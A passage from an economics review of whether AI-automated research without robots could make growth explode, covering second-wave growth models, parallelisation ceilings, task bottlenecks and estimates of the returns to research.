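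The research group Forethought, where Davidson works, treats chip production as a separate loop. The central example in its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* is robots that mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, the loop that relies most on robots.

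Human workers could keep a weaker version of it going. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs people's physical work and makes them more productive, before robots take over that work. This stage fits the claim that growth could speed up without robots, but the number of workers would still limit how many factories and data centres could be built at once.

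### Assumptions behind the dates

The simulated dates also depend on very high investment. Davidson and colleagues set the invested shares of output at 41% and 25%, the second for computing, and call these values unrealistic. If both shares come out of the same output, only about a third remains for everything else.

Actual spending on computing is much lower. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the five companies that dominate spending on AI infrastructure invested $155 billion in 2022 and forecast $755 billion for 2026. The forecast equals about 2.6% of America's 2024 GDP, roughly a tenth of the share in the simulations, and some of the money goes to other countries. If spending kept growing by almost 50% a year, it would take nearly six years to reach a quarter of 2024 GDP, about when the fastest simulated economy reaches its singularity. More realistic investment would delay the dates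 but leave the thresholds unchanged, because investment shares do not appear in the condition.

The simulations also assume that AI takes over its full share of tasks on the first day and never takes on more. The sudden start makes the dates too early, since companies would need time to adopt the technology. Keeping the shares fixed makes them too late, because an AI workforce that had taken over all software research would probably soon learn to do more than 5% of the work elsewhere.

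The thresholds are sensitive to how easily one task can substitute for another. Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1. Suppose AI does 5% of the tasks in a sector and the AI workforce becomes a million times as large. With an elasticity of 1, the sector's effective labour doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by only 5%, and no further increase in the AI workforce can add much. At that lower elasticity, the 5% of tasks outside software research, which help to produce the six-year date, would contribute very little. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

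Recent experience gives some reason to doubt the higher elasticity. The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling every seven months, and software efficiency has been tripling each year. If AI programs have become cheaper to run as quickly as they have become cheaper to train, the potential AI workforce is growing about tenfold a year. With an elasticity of 1 and AI doing 5% of production tasks, that would raise output by about 7% a year even before capital adjusted. No increase close to that size has occurred. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise output by an average of 0.8% over the next three years. AI may still do far less than 5% of production work, or its work may be a poor substitute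 for the rest.

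## Growth theories in which more researchers do not bring faster growth

In all the models so far, a shortage of researchers limits growth, and AI would ease that shortage. Other theorists attribute steady growth to something else, and in most of their theories automating research would do less to speed up growth.

### More researchers, more products

*Growth without Scale Effects* (Young 1998) introduced the first of the second-wave endogenous growth models, in which even a fixed population can sustain steady growth. The model incorporates Seabury Gilfillan's 1935 observation that inventors tend to solve one problem in many ways. A 1901 book, for example, listed 20 ways of guiding a piston rod.

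In these models, a larger market makes invention more profitable, so more firms enter, each with its own product. They keep entering until a typical firm sells no more and can afford no more research than before. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten to each, and every product improves by 2% a year. If the population doubles, 2,000 researchers work on 200 products, still ten to each, and every product still improves by 2% a year. The wider choice gives people a one-time gain. With an elasticity of substitution of 4 between products, doubling the range raises output per person by 26%.

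In Young's equations, the general cost of developing and launching products affects the number of products but not how fast they improve. If AI cut that cost by a factor of 1,000, there would be 1,000 times as many products and, at the same elasticity, output per person would rise tenfold. Growth would then return to its old rate. A semi-endogenous model with returns to research of 1/3 gives the same tenfold gain from a thousandfold increase in research effort, so the two theories can predict equally large booms from different causes.

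Without robots, however, AI would cut only part of the cost of launching a new product. People would still have to equip a production line for each one, so the range of products would grow less. By Young's equations, firms would then do more research on each product, and growth would rise. The prediction of unchanged growth therefore holds only if AI cuts the cost of launching a product by as much as the cost of improving one.

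### The excess-variety objection

Philip Trammell raised a problem with these models in *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* (2025), which he summarises in *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*. If spreading researchers over many products holds growth back, concentrating them on a few should speed it up.

Suppose each product's quality improves at a rate proportional to the research on it. Moving all 1,000 researchers onto ten of the 100 products would put 100 on each, and those ten would improve by 20% a year. At an elasticity of 4, dropping the other 90 products would at first reduce output by a little over half, but faster growth would make up the loss in under five years.

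Trammell found that in almost all second-wave models, shrinking the range of products fast enough produces infinite output in arbitrarily little time. This requires that researchers can switch products instantly and that the range can shrink smoothly towards nothing. With realistic frictions, narrowing the range and subsidising research on the remaining products would still be hugely worthwhile, and any country, firm or foundation could have tried it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that in these models, permanently returning to the product range of early modern times would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of income.

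Trammell sees two ways to resolve this problem. One is to accept that the economy has always been extremely inefficient, because each inventor needs a separate product to profit from, so researchers keep duplicating each other's work. AI researchers that coordinated well enough to avoid this could bring extremely fast growth, even if they could build nothing and were no cleverer or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. This theory is the most favourable here to research without robots, but Trammell thinks it much less plausible than the other resolution.

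The other possible explanation is that research on any single product has severely diminishing returns, so concentrating researchers on ten products would achieve little. Young's model has this feature, and Trammell told a reader that progress in it rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 10 researchers to 100 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 10,000. *The Extreme Inefficiency* calls such steeply diminishing returns empirically questionable, and objects that assuming them comes close to assuming the conclusion.

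The most recent defence of the second-wave approach is *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026). They accept that each product gets harder to improve, but argue that new products offer fresh room for improvement. Film cameras, for example, improved until makers had little left to refine, and then digital cameras gave them more to improve. When they fit their model to American data, better products account for 1.67 percentage points of 2% annual growth, and a range of products that widens with the population accounts for the rest. In their model, growth would fall only to 1.78% if the population stopped growing, whereas in a semi-endogenous model it would eventually fall to zero. To avoid Trammell's objection, they too set a maximum rate at which any product can improve.

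### A ceiling on speed

A limit on the growth rate could also explain steady growth by itself. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which adding researchers moves growth closer to a fixed maximum but never beyond it, perhaps because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Suppose each 2% improvement in technology takes six months of analysis by one team, followed by a six-month experiment. More teams can divide the analysis among themselves, but they can't shorten the experiment.

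| Research teams | Months per improvement | Growth of technology per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 9 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 6.6 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 6.06 | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.006 | 4.0% |

Research effort multiplied over decades without speeding up growth. A ceiling like this can explain that only if growth was close to the ceiling that whole time. In that case, AI researchers would add very little to growth unless they raised the ceiling.

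This assumption greatly affects forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets the parallelisation parameter λ at 3/4 regardless of the number of researchers, and calculates that a decade of rapid growth in AI research would raise total factor productivity about fiftyfold. If growth were capped at 4% a year, technology would advance by less than 50% in that decade. The paper also describes how λ might fall as the number of researchers grows, if they take on the most easily divided tasks first.

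Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that at any given time there must be some ceiling on the pace of research, however many researchers there are. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. But better tools can raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, a term that also covers software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

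If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models still hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth can still become explosive, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

Copies of one AI system may be easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge, but they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

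Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than any ceiling has, which would make the ceiling mainly a future concern. The case for a ceiling is strong, but almost nobody has measured how high it is or how fast it rises. One experiment Trammell proposes is to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time and see when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

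### Creative destruction

A third group of theories concerns the incentive to invent. Suppose a new engine design costs $50 million to develop and earns $10 million a year until a rival produces a better one. The design is a good investment if that takes ten years, but it loses money if that takes four, and firms that expect a loss will not start. Economists call it creative destruction when new products wipe out the profits of old ones. It can limit growth even when researchers are plentiful, because firms expect too little profit from inventing.

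AI would reduce both the cost of an invention and the time its inventor has to profit from it. If the engine design cost only $5 million, it would pay for itself in six months, so innovation could speed up. But innovation could keep speeding up only if costs kept falling as fast as the period of profit shrank. Trammell and Korinek point out that many models of creative destruction already treat capital as the only input to research, as if machines did all of it, and still do not predict explosive growth.

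Partial automation could even slow growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, presents a model in which technology develops in two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. According to Trammell and Korinek, this shortens the monopoly that a firm gains by investing in the other stage. Firms therefore invest less in that stage, which slows growth more than AI speeds it up.

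In the model by Aghion and colleagues, new firms invent products and existing firms improve them. A 10% subsidy for inventing products lowers long-run growth by about 0.43 percentage points, because new competitors reduce the profits that pay for improvements. A 10% subsidy for improving products raises growth by almost half a percentage point, and equal subsidies for both leave it unchanged. AI that lowered the costs of inventing and improving products would have the same effects in the model, so it would raise long-run growth only if it cut the cost of improving products more than the cost of inventing them.

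Aghion and colleagues stress that these figures are illustrative. The figures leave out what other firms learn from each new product, and including it could make subsidies for invention raise growth. The threat to profits also matters less where governments or foundations pay for research directly. Both models show that automating research could backfire, but neither is evidence that it would.

### Why the data fit several theories

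Economists designed all these theories to fit a century of steady growth alongside a rapidly growing research workforce, so that history can't show which is right. Estimates of the returns to research don't settle the question either, because they measure only the ratio λ/β. Trammell and Korinek note that both parameters could be very low or very high. Returns would be 1/3 if λ were 1 and β were 3, and also if λ were 0.03 and β were 0.09, but a thousandfold increase in research effort would initially make progress 1,000 times as fast in the first case and only 1.2 times as fast in the second.

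A more direct test would be to check whether stronger incentives for research raise the growth rate permanently or only temporarily. According to Aghion and colleagues, nobody has convincingly shown which, because economies can take so long to adjust that a temporary rise is hard to distinguish from a permanent one.

Evidence from individual firms and products is mixed. Aghion and colleagues cite work by Christopher Laincz and Pietro Peretto, who found that the number of American firms has grown with the population while the number of research workers per firm has stayed roughly constant. This fits the second-wave account. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that individual products need more and more research to keep improving steadily. This contradicts the original second-wave models but not the newer version, in which firms move on to new products.

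Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per unit of research effort. He also gives some weight to the second-wave account because many growth theorists favour it, though he suspects that they publish more on the subject partly because that account leaves them more problems to solve.

### New goods and measured growth

Technology could also advance faster without raising measured growth by much. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantities of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year, until somebody invents the string quartet. The number of performances then grows by 1% a year. When people spend half their money on music,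 GDP grows by 3% a year, and as that share rises, growth falls towards 1%. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they have music as well.

Similarly, anyone can open unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. If AI researchers mostly invented new kinds of goods, people might become much better off while GDP grew at an ordinary rate. Surveys can estimate how much people value a new product when it first appears, but they would not solve this problem, because what people want to buy changes as they get richer.

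This also gives defenders of second-wave models another reply to the excess-variety objection, which assumes that people would accept a large enough quantity of old products in place of new ones. If people tire of more of the same, spreading research over many products can make them better off even though it slows measured growth. Trammell considers such preferences more realistic, but has found it hard to build a second-wave theory on them without somewhat contrived assumptions.

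New goods would hold down measured growth by an uncertain amount. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), Trammell thinks the effect is real and underappreciated even in an economy where AI and robots do everything, but not a very strong reason to expect slow GDP growth there.

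## Models of research as a chain of tasks

Most of the models so far count AI systems as extra researchers, as if each could do everything a human researcher does. In practice, AI may do some parts of a project in seconds and be unable to do others. Developing a drug, for example, involves choosing a target in the body, designing a molecule, making it, and testing it on cells, animals and people. An AI system that designed the molecule instantly would save only the time and money that now go into design. Some economists therefore model research as a chain of tasks and calculate how much the whole process speeds up when machines improve at some of them.

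### A laboratory with a fixed budget

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models how a laboratory can make the most progress on a fixed budget. People can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. The laboratory gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply, then divides its money among the tasks. Its rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how good machines are at them, and how strongly the tasks limit one another.

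His main examples combine the tasks with a harmonic mean, which is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If two tasks both start at 1 and one rises to a million, their harmonic mean rises only from 1 to just under 2. A project then behaves like a series of steps done one after another, where the slow steps take most of the time. Computer scientists use the same average in Amdahl's law to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system.

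American and OECD statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending, so Benjamin Jones assigns the other third to machines. Suppose those machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Progress becomes 2.25 times as fast, for two reasons:

- Machine tasks took a third of the project's time, because a laboratory that divides its budget well spends time and money on tasks in the same proportions. Removing them leaves two thirds of the time, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast.
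- Machine tasks also took a third of the money. The laboratory can now spend its whole budget on people, which makes the human tasks 1.5 times as fast again.

But much of that third pays for things AI can't replace, such as telescopes, particle accelerators, buildings and electricity. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, it frees a sixth of the time and a sixth of the money. Each saving multiplies the pace of progress by 1.2, so together they make it 1.44 times as fast. In general, the greatest possible speed-up equals 1 divided by the square of the share of spending that AI doesn't free up.

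### Taking over human tasks

Larger gains require machines to take over tasks from people. Let m be the multiple by which machines improve (Benjamin Jones writes λ, but it has nothing to do with the parallelisation parameter), and let h be the fraction of their present tasks that people keep. If machines start with half of all tasks and a third of the spending, his formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / [(2 − h)/(3√m) + 2h/3]²

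The first term comes from the machine tasks and the second from the human ones. The table gives the results.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than now | 10 times as good | 100 times as good | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

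Automating the first quarter of the human tasks would raise the maximum only from 2.25 to 4, while going from 90% to 99% automation would raise it from 225 to 22,500. This is because once machines do everything else instantly, the remaining human tasks take up all the time and money. Cutting those tasks to a tenth makes each project a tenth as long and leaves ten times as much money for each remaining task.

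Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. With a harmonic mean, no level of machine ability can achieve this until machines take over roughly half of the human tasks. Jones applies this result to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If people still have to do more than half of their present research tasks outside a computer, even millions of such geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold.

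The right-hand column overstates the speed-up possible without robots, because its figures are based on laboratory equipment and buildings also becoming infinitely good. If the equipment and buildings that account for half of machine spending do not improve, automating 90% of the human tasks speeds up research by at most 18 times, rather than 225. If people also keep 30% of their tasks because these are manual, the maximum is about 7 times.

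These are the initial speed-ups, before ideas get harder to find. If the difficulty parameter β is 3, making research permanently seven times as productive eventually makes technology about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been. Making research permanently 225 times as productive eventually makes technology about six times as advanced.

Much smaller gains could still be important. Benjamin Jones notes that if AI raised growth in total factor productivity (TFP) from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today. That increase in growth is the 1.44-fold speed-up from AI that covers half of the present machine tasks. But to sustain the faster growth for 150 years, AI would have to keep improving research as ideas got harder to find.

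### How strongly research tasks limit one another

The results depend heavily on the elasticity. Raising it from 0.5 to 2/3 increases the maximum from 225 to 3,375, while lowering it to 0.3 reduces the maximum to 48.

The most direct estimate comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of how research teams' results depend on their individual members. They found bottlenecks in all the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they analysed, and in the typical field a team's results were close to the harmonic mean of its members' results. Their evidence concerns how much a weaker colleague holds back a stronger one, and experiments might limit thinking more or less than that.

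Benjamin Jones also uses computers as an example. His computer takes a minute to solve the equations behind one large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster. In a published comment on his paper, Bronwyn Hall makes a similar point about particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the work. New tools can also create new tasks for people.

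This history shows that speeding up a few tasks enormously is not enough to raise growth, but it can't show how much computers contributed. Charles Jones (2026) suggests in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. If ideas were getting harder to find all along, research could have stagnated without computers.

He makes the same point about bottlenecks as Benjamin Jones, but his examples of tasks people still do are choosing which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. AI that could do research would make those choices itself, so the bottlenecks that matter for research without robots are the physical ones.

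### Why fields differ

The share of spending that AI cannot affect varies greatly between fields. If it is 5% in a branch of software, the maximum speed-up under the rule above is 400-fold. If it is 60% in a field that relies on experiments, the maximum is less than threefold. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics. He cites AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a radical improvement at one task that has not done much to speed up drug design as a whole.

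He then identifies a second bottleneck outside the laboratory. People need food, housing, transport and medical care, and cannot easily replace one with more of another, so the sectors that advance slowly hold back the whole economy. The same is true within health, where curing one disease adds only a little to life expectancy if people soon die of another. A tenfold acceleration of the economy would therefore require AI to overcome the bottlenecks in most fields, not only in those where it works best.

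### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to production and test it on American data. They call bottlenecks weak links and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it becomes cheaper.

Total factor productivity (TFP) in American private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But they also calculate that TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that further improvements would hardly have mattered. Growth continued because machines went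 from doing a third of all tasks in 1950 to about four fifths in 2023.

Computers' share of business income is independent evidence for weak links. The share rose to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has multiplied. If the elasticity of substitution were above 1, the vast increase in cheap computing should have raised the share.

The 87% figure is less certain. To find out which tasks firms had automated, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation proceeded at half the estimated speed, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. At the estimated speed but with an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57%.

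Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much GDP would rise if AI became infinitely good at some tasks in production and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, to which they assign a third of GDP, would raise it by just under 20%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives a similar figure, 19%, from an article Charles Jones published that summer. In that article, cognitive work makes up half of the economy's inputs. Jones and Tonetti's formula also gives 19% for that larger share if the elasticity is 0.2.

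These gains are small partly because the calculation holds all other work constant, so the office workers AI replaces produce nothing elsewhere. The calculation also leaves out anything the AI might invent, which matters more for research.

### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti include inventions in a simulation of future growth. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set λ at 1 and β at 3, in line with standard estimates.

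If automation continues at its historical pace, growth accelerates for at least the next 50 years, but so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The 13% figure comes from Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft. In their January draft, the gain was 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Slides for a talk by Charles Jones in May show a path slightly above the March one.

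In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must still do some essential tasks. The slow path therefore depends on both the assumed speed of automation and weak links.

Neither simulation automates research alone, because Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy. Research involves more thinking and less manual work than most production, so AI could speed it up much sooner. The simulations may therefore underestimate AI's effect on research. They also overestimate how much of production could be automated without robots, because they include machines gradually taking over physical tasks.

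In the case closest to the claim, people permanently keep 3% of tasks. Growth accelerates at first, then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at the tasks left to them. They chose that rate by introspection. Trammell and Korinek's model instead assumes that new technology makes every worker proportionally more effective. The difference matters greatly when people keep all the physical work. Research can keep raising output without robots if better tools, materials and instructions let an electrician wire twice as many houses, but progress eventually stalls if it comes almost entirely from giving tasks to machines. The historical estimates support the second view, but they count many tools that help workers as machines that have taken over part of a task.

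Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. On the optimistic side, Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because general-purpose robots should match typical human workers by about 2030. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. Bayesian Investor argues that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could not yet show the effects of such general AI. This forecast does not support fast growth from research alone, because it relies on robots to remove the weak links.

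### Saturating returns to intelligence

The economist Ioana Marinescu and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argue more directly for physical limits in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Physical work changes the world, and intelligence helps people choose better changes. AI can expand the intelligence sector as fast as computing advances, but the physical sector expands only as fast as people can build equipment and train workers. If the two sectors complement each other, the returns to additional intelligence level off however fast AI improves.

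With the figures from the bakery example (an even split of costs and an elasticity of 0.5), ten times as much intelligence raises output 1.8-fold. A hundred times as much raises it only 1.98-fold, just below the limit of 2. A very intelligent system may therefore add little to what a moderately intelligent one has already achieved.

The ceiling on output depends on the amount and quality of physical inputs. Better planning alone can't raise it, but inventing a stronger alloy or a faster way to build can, because the same workers and machines then accomplish more. Better-designed research may also need fewer experiments to answer a question. Saturation is therefore a convincing reason to doubt that more thinking could produce unlimited output today, but a weaker reason to doubt that new technology could speed up growth. However, each invention that raises the ceiling may itself need physical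 tests first.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

All these ceilings rest on the assumption that machines stop taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive, provided AI takes over new tasks fast enough as it advances.

Jones and Tonetti's equations help to show what "fast enough" means. Suppose machines already do their own tasks so well that only human tasks limit output. If machines then take over half of those human tasks, the same people can put twice as much effort into each remaining task, and there are half as many slow tasks left. With an elasticity of 0.5, output quadruples. In general, the same number of people can produce output in proportion to

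(1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1 − elasticity))

At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by about 4% a year if machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Automation at a constant pace therefore brings steady growth, even though the tasks still done by humans remain a bottleneck. Explosive growth requires a feedback loop in which progress in AI speeds up automation.

Davidson and colleagues put the returns to chip research at 5. Suppose that whenever the AI workforce doubles, AI takes over another 7% of the tasks that chip researchers still do. At an elasticity of 0.5, effective research effort rises by about 15%. With returns of 5, a dollar eventually buys about twice as much computing power, which doubles the AI workforce again. If AI takes over more than 7% of the remaining tasks each time, each round of growth is larger than the last. With an elasticity of 0.3,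 the threshold is about 9%. AI has to keep meeting these seemingly low thresholds as the remaining tasks get harder to automate. More copies of the same system would probably not be enough, so the systems would have to acquire new abilities.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn from data. When tasks complement one another, automation keeps spreading. Firms direct more capital towards the tasks with little data, and machines improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at those they already do. Eventually, machines do all the production. The model gives a reason to doubt that the tasks people do now will always need people, but it assumes machines can learn every task, including the physical ones.

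If people keep the physical tasks, the human share of tasks cannot fall below the physical share, however quickly AI takes over the rest. If that share is 20% and the elasticity is 0.5, the same number of people can achieve at most 25 times as much as if they did every task themselves. With the returns of 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the whole economy, this 25-fold rise in research effort would eventually make TFP 2.8 times as high. In chip research, returns of 5 would imply a ten-million-fold gain, though chipmakers would probably meet physical limits long before that. Growth could not keep accelerating forever in either case.

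Software research largely avoids this limit, but in Davidson and colleagues' model it does not raise output by itself. In other fields, specialised laboratory machines could reduce the physical share of the work.

Physical tasks limit research less than they limit production. Research and development is only about 3% of the economy, so a country could hire several times as many laboratory technicians without emptying its building sites and hospitals. The ceiling of 25 applies to a fixed number of people, and employing five times as many could in principle raise it to 125. The country could not expand its whole physical workforce in the same way, because few people would be left to recruit once displaced office workers had retrained for manual jobs.

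## Estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find

Even if AI could do every part of research, each advance might take more research than the one before. Or useful ideas might be finite, so that beyond some point no amount of research would help. Economists have measured the increase in research needed per advance in many fields, but they know much less about whether useful ideas are finite.

### Measuring research productivity

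The standard estimate of the returns to research, about 1/3 for the American economy, comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 plant breeders raise wheat yields by 1% a year, and a generation later the same 1% takes 200 breeders, research productivity has halved. They test whether research productivity stays constant, as Romer's equation implies.

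Nobody counts the researchers behind most products, so Bloom and colleagues usually start from research spending. They divide it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For computer chips, they add up the research budgets of more than 35 companies, weighting the budget of a conglomerate such as IBM by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors.

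The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen by 6.8% a year. Research productivity for seed yields has fallen by about 5% a year. Research effort in the American economy as a whole has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

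The medical figures are rougher because Bloom and colleagues measure research on cancer and heart disease by counting scientific publications. They measure pharmaceutical output by counting newly approved drugs, which gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one. Still, research productivity fell in almost every case they examined.

### From two growth rates to the returns to research

A steep fall in research productivity does not necessarily mean a high difficulty parameter (β), because β measures how much harder research gets with each improvement in technology, not with each passing year. If the parallelisation parameter (λ) is 1, research productivity falls by β per cent whenever technology improves by 1%. Therefore

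β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

Transistor density grew by 35% a year, so β for chips is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and the returns to research (λ/β) are about 5. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply TFP growth of about 1.65% a year, so β is about 3.1 and the returns are 0.32. Productivity fell faster in chip research than in research overall, but the returns to chip research are about 16 times as high because chips improved much faster.

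When technology grows steadily, a shortcut that works for any value of λ is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, both methods give 5, because research effort also grew by about 6.8% a year.

In an online appendix, Bloom and colleagues repeat their calculations assuming that the cost of hiring an equally able researcher rose one percentage point a year faster than graduates' earnings. This roughly accounts for the possibility that graduates became less able on average as more people went to college. The table shows some of the results, with returns calculated as 1/β.

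| What researchers improved | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Transistor density | 1971–2014 | 5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| TFP in the chip industry | 1975–2011 | 4.6% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| TFP in American agriculture | 1970–2007 | 2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2.3–5.1% | 2.6–5.7 | 0.2–0.4 |
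| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.2–8.9% | 3.8–6.4 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | 10.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ranges for wheat and corn come from two measures of research spending. The choice of measure can change even the direction of the estimate. For cotton, research productivity fell by 2.4% a year by one measure and rose by 2.3% a year by the other.

Davidson and colleagues' prediction of explosive growth depends mostly on chips, which are the outlier. If the returns to chip research were 3.3 instead of 5, AI that worked only on chip research would have to do 30% of the tasks to make growth explosive, rather than 20%. Even 3.3 may be too high. Trammell and Korinek point out that the calculation assumes chip research gained nothing from other industries. If chipmakers benefited from advances in optics and chemistry that others paid for, their own research achieved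 less than the calculation implies.

### Software

Estimates for software matter because returns above 1 would let AI research keep speeding itself up without better chips. Trammell and Korinek base their figure on a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who found that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown more slowly than this efficiency, so the shortcut gives returns above 1.

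But the shortcut leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. For illustration, if the number of researchers grew by 50% in a year (0.58 doublings) while software efficiency doubled, the returns would be 1/0.58, or 1.7. If the computing power used for experiments also tripled that year (1.58 doublings) and mattered as much as the researchers, research effort would have grown by 1.08 doublings and the returns would be 0.92. Whether the loop can sustain itself may therefore depend on how one counts the computing power used for experiments.

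In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho tried to improve on the method of dividing growth rates. Their best data come from Stockfish, a chess program, for which they estimate returns of 0.825. For four other kinds of software, they give ranges that have a 90% chance of containing the true value, if their statistical model is right.

| Software | 90% range for the returns to research |
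|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The other ranges include values both below and above 1, which lead to very different outcomes. At returns of 0.825, a 1% increase in the AI workforce would eventually grow to 5.7% through the software loop and then stop, while at 1.1 it would keep growing.

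Even the chess estimate is weak evidence that effort caused the progress. The link between the two is statistically significant, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not correct for progress attracting effort, as when programmers join a project because it is doing well. They also conclude that dividing growth rates probably overstates the returns in chess substantially. The figures above 1 for AI software and 5 for chips both come from dividing growth rates, so they may also be too high.

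### Are researchers getting harder to find?

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from a fall in researchers' average ability rather than ideas getting harder to find. The share of Americans working in research has tripled since the 1960s, mainly because the share of the workforce with a college degree rose from about 10% in 1960 to 37% in 2017. If the most able people would have gone to college anyway, the newcomers lowered the average ability of researchers.

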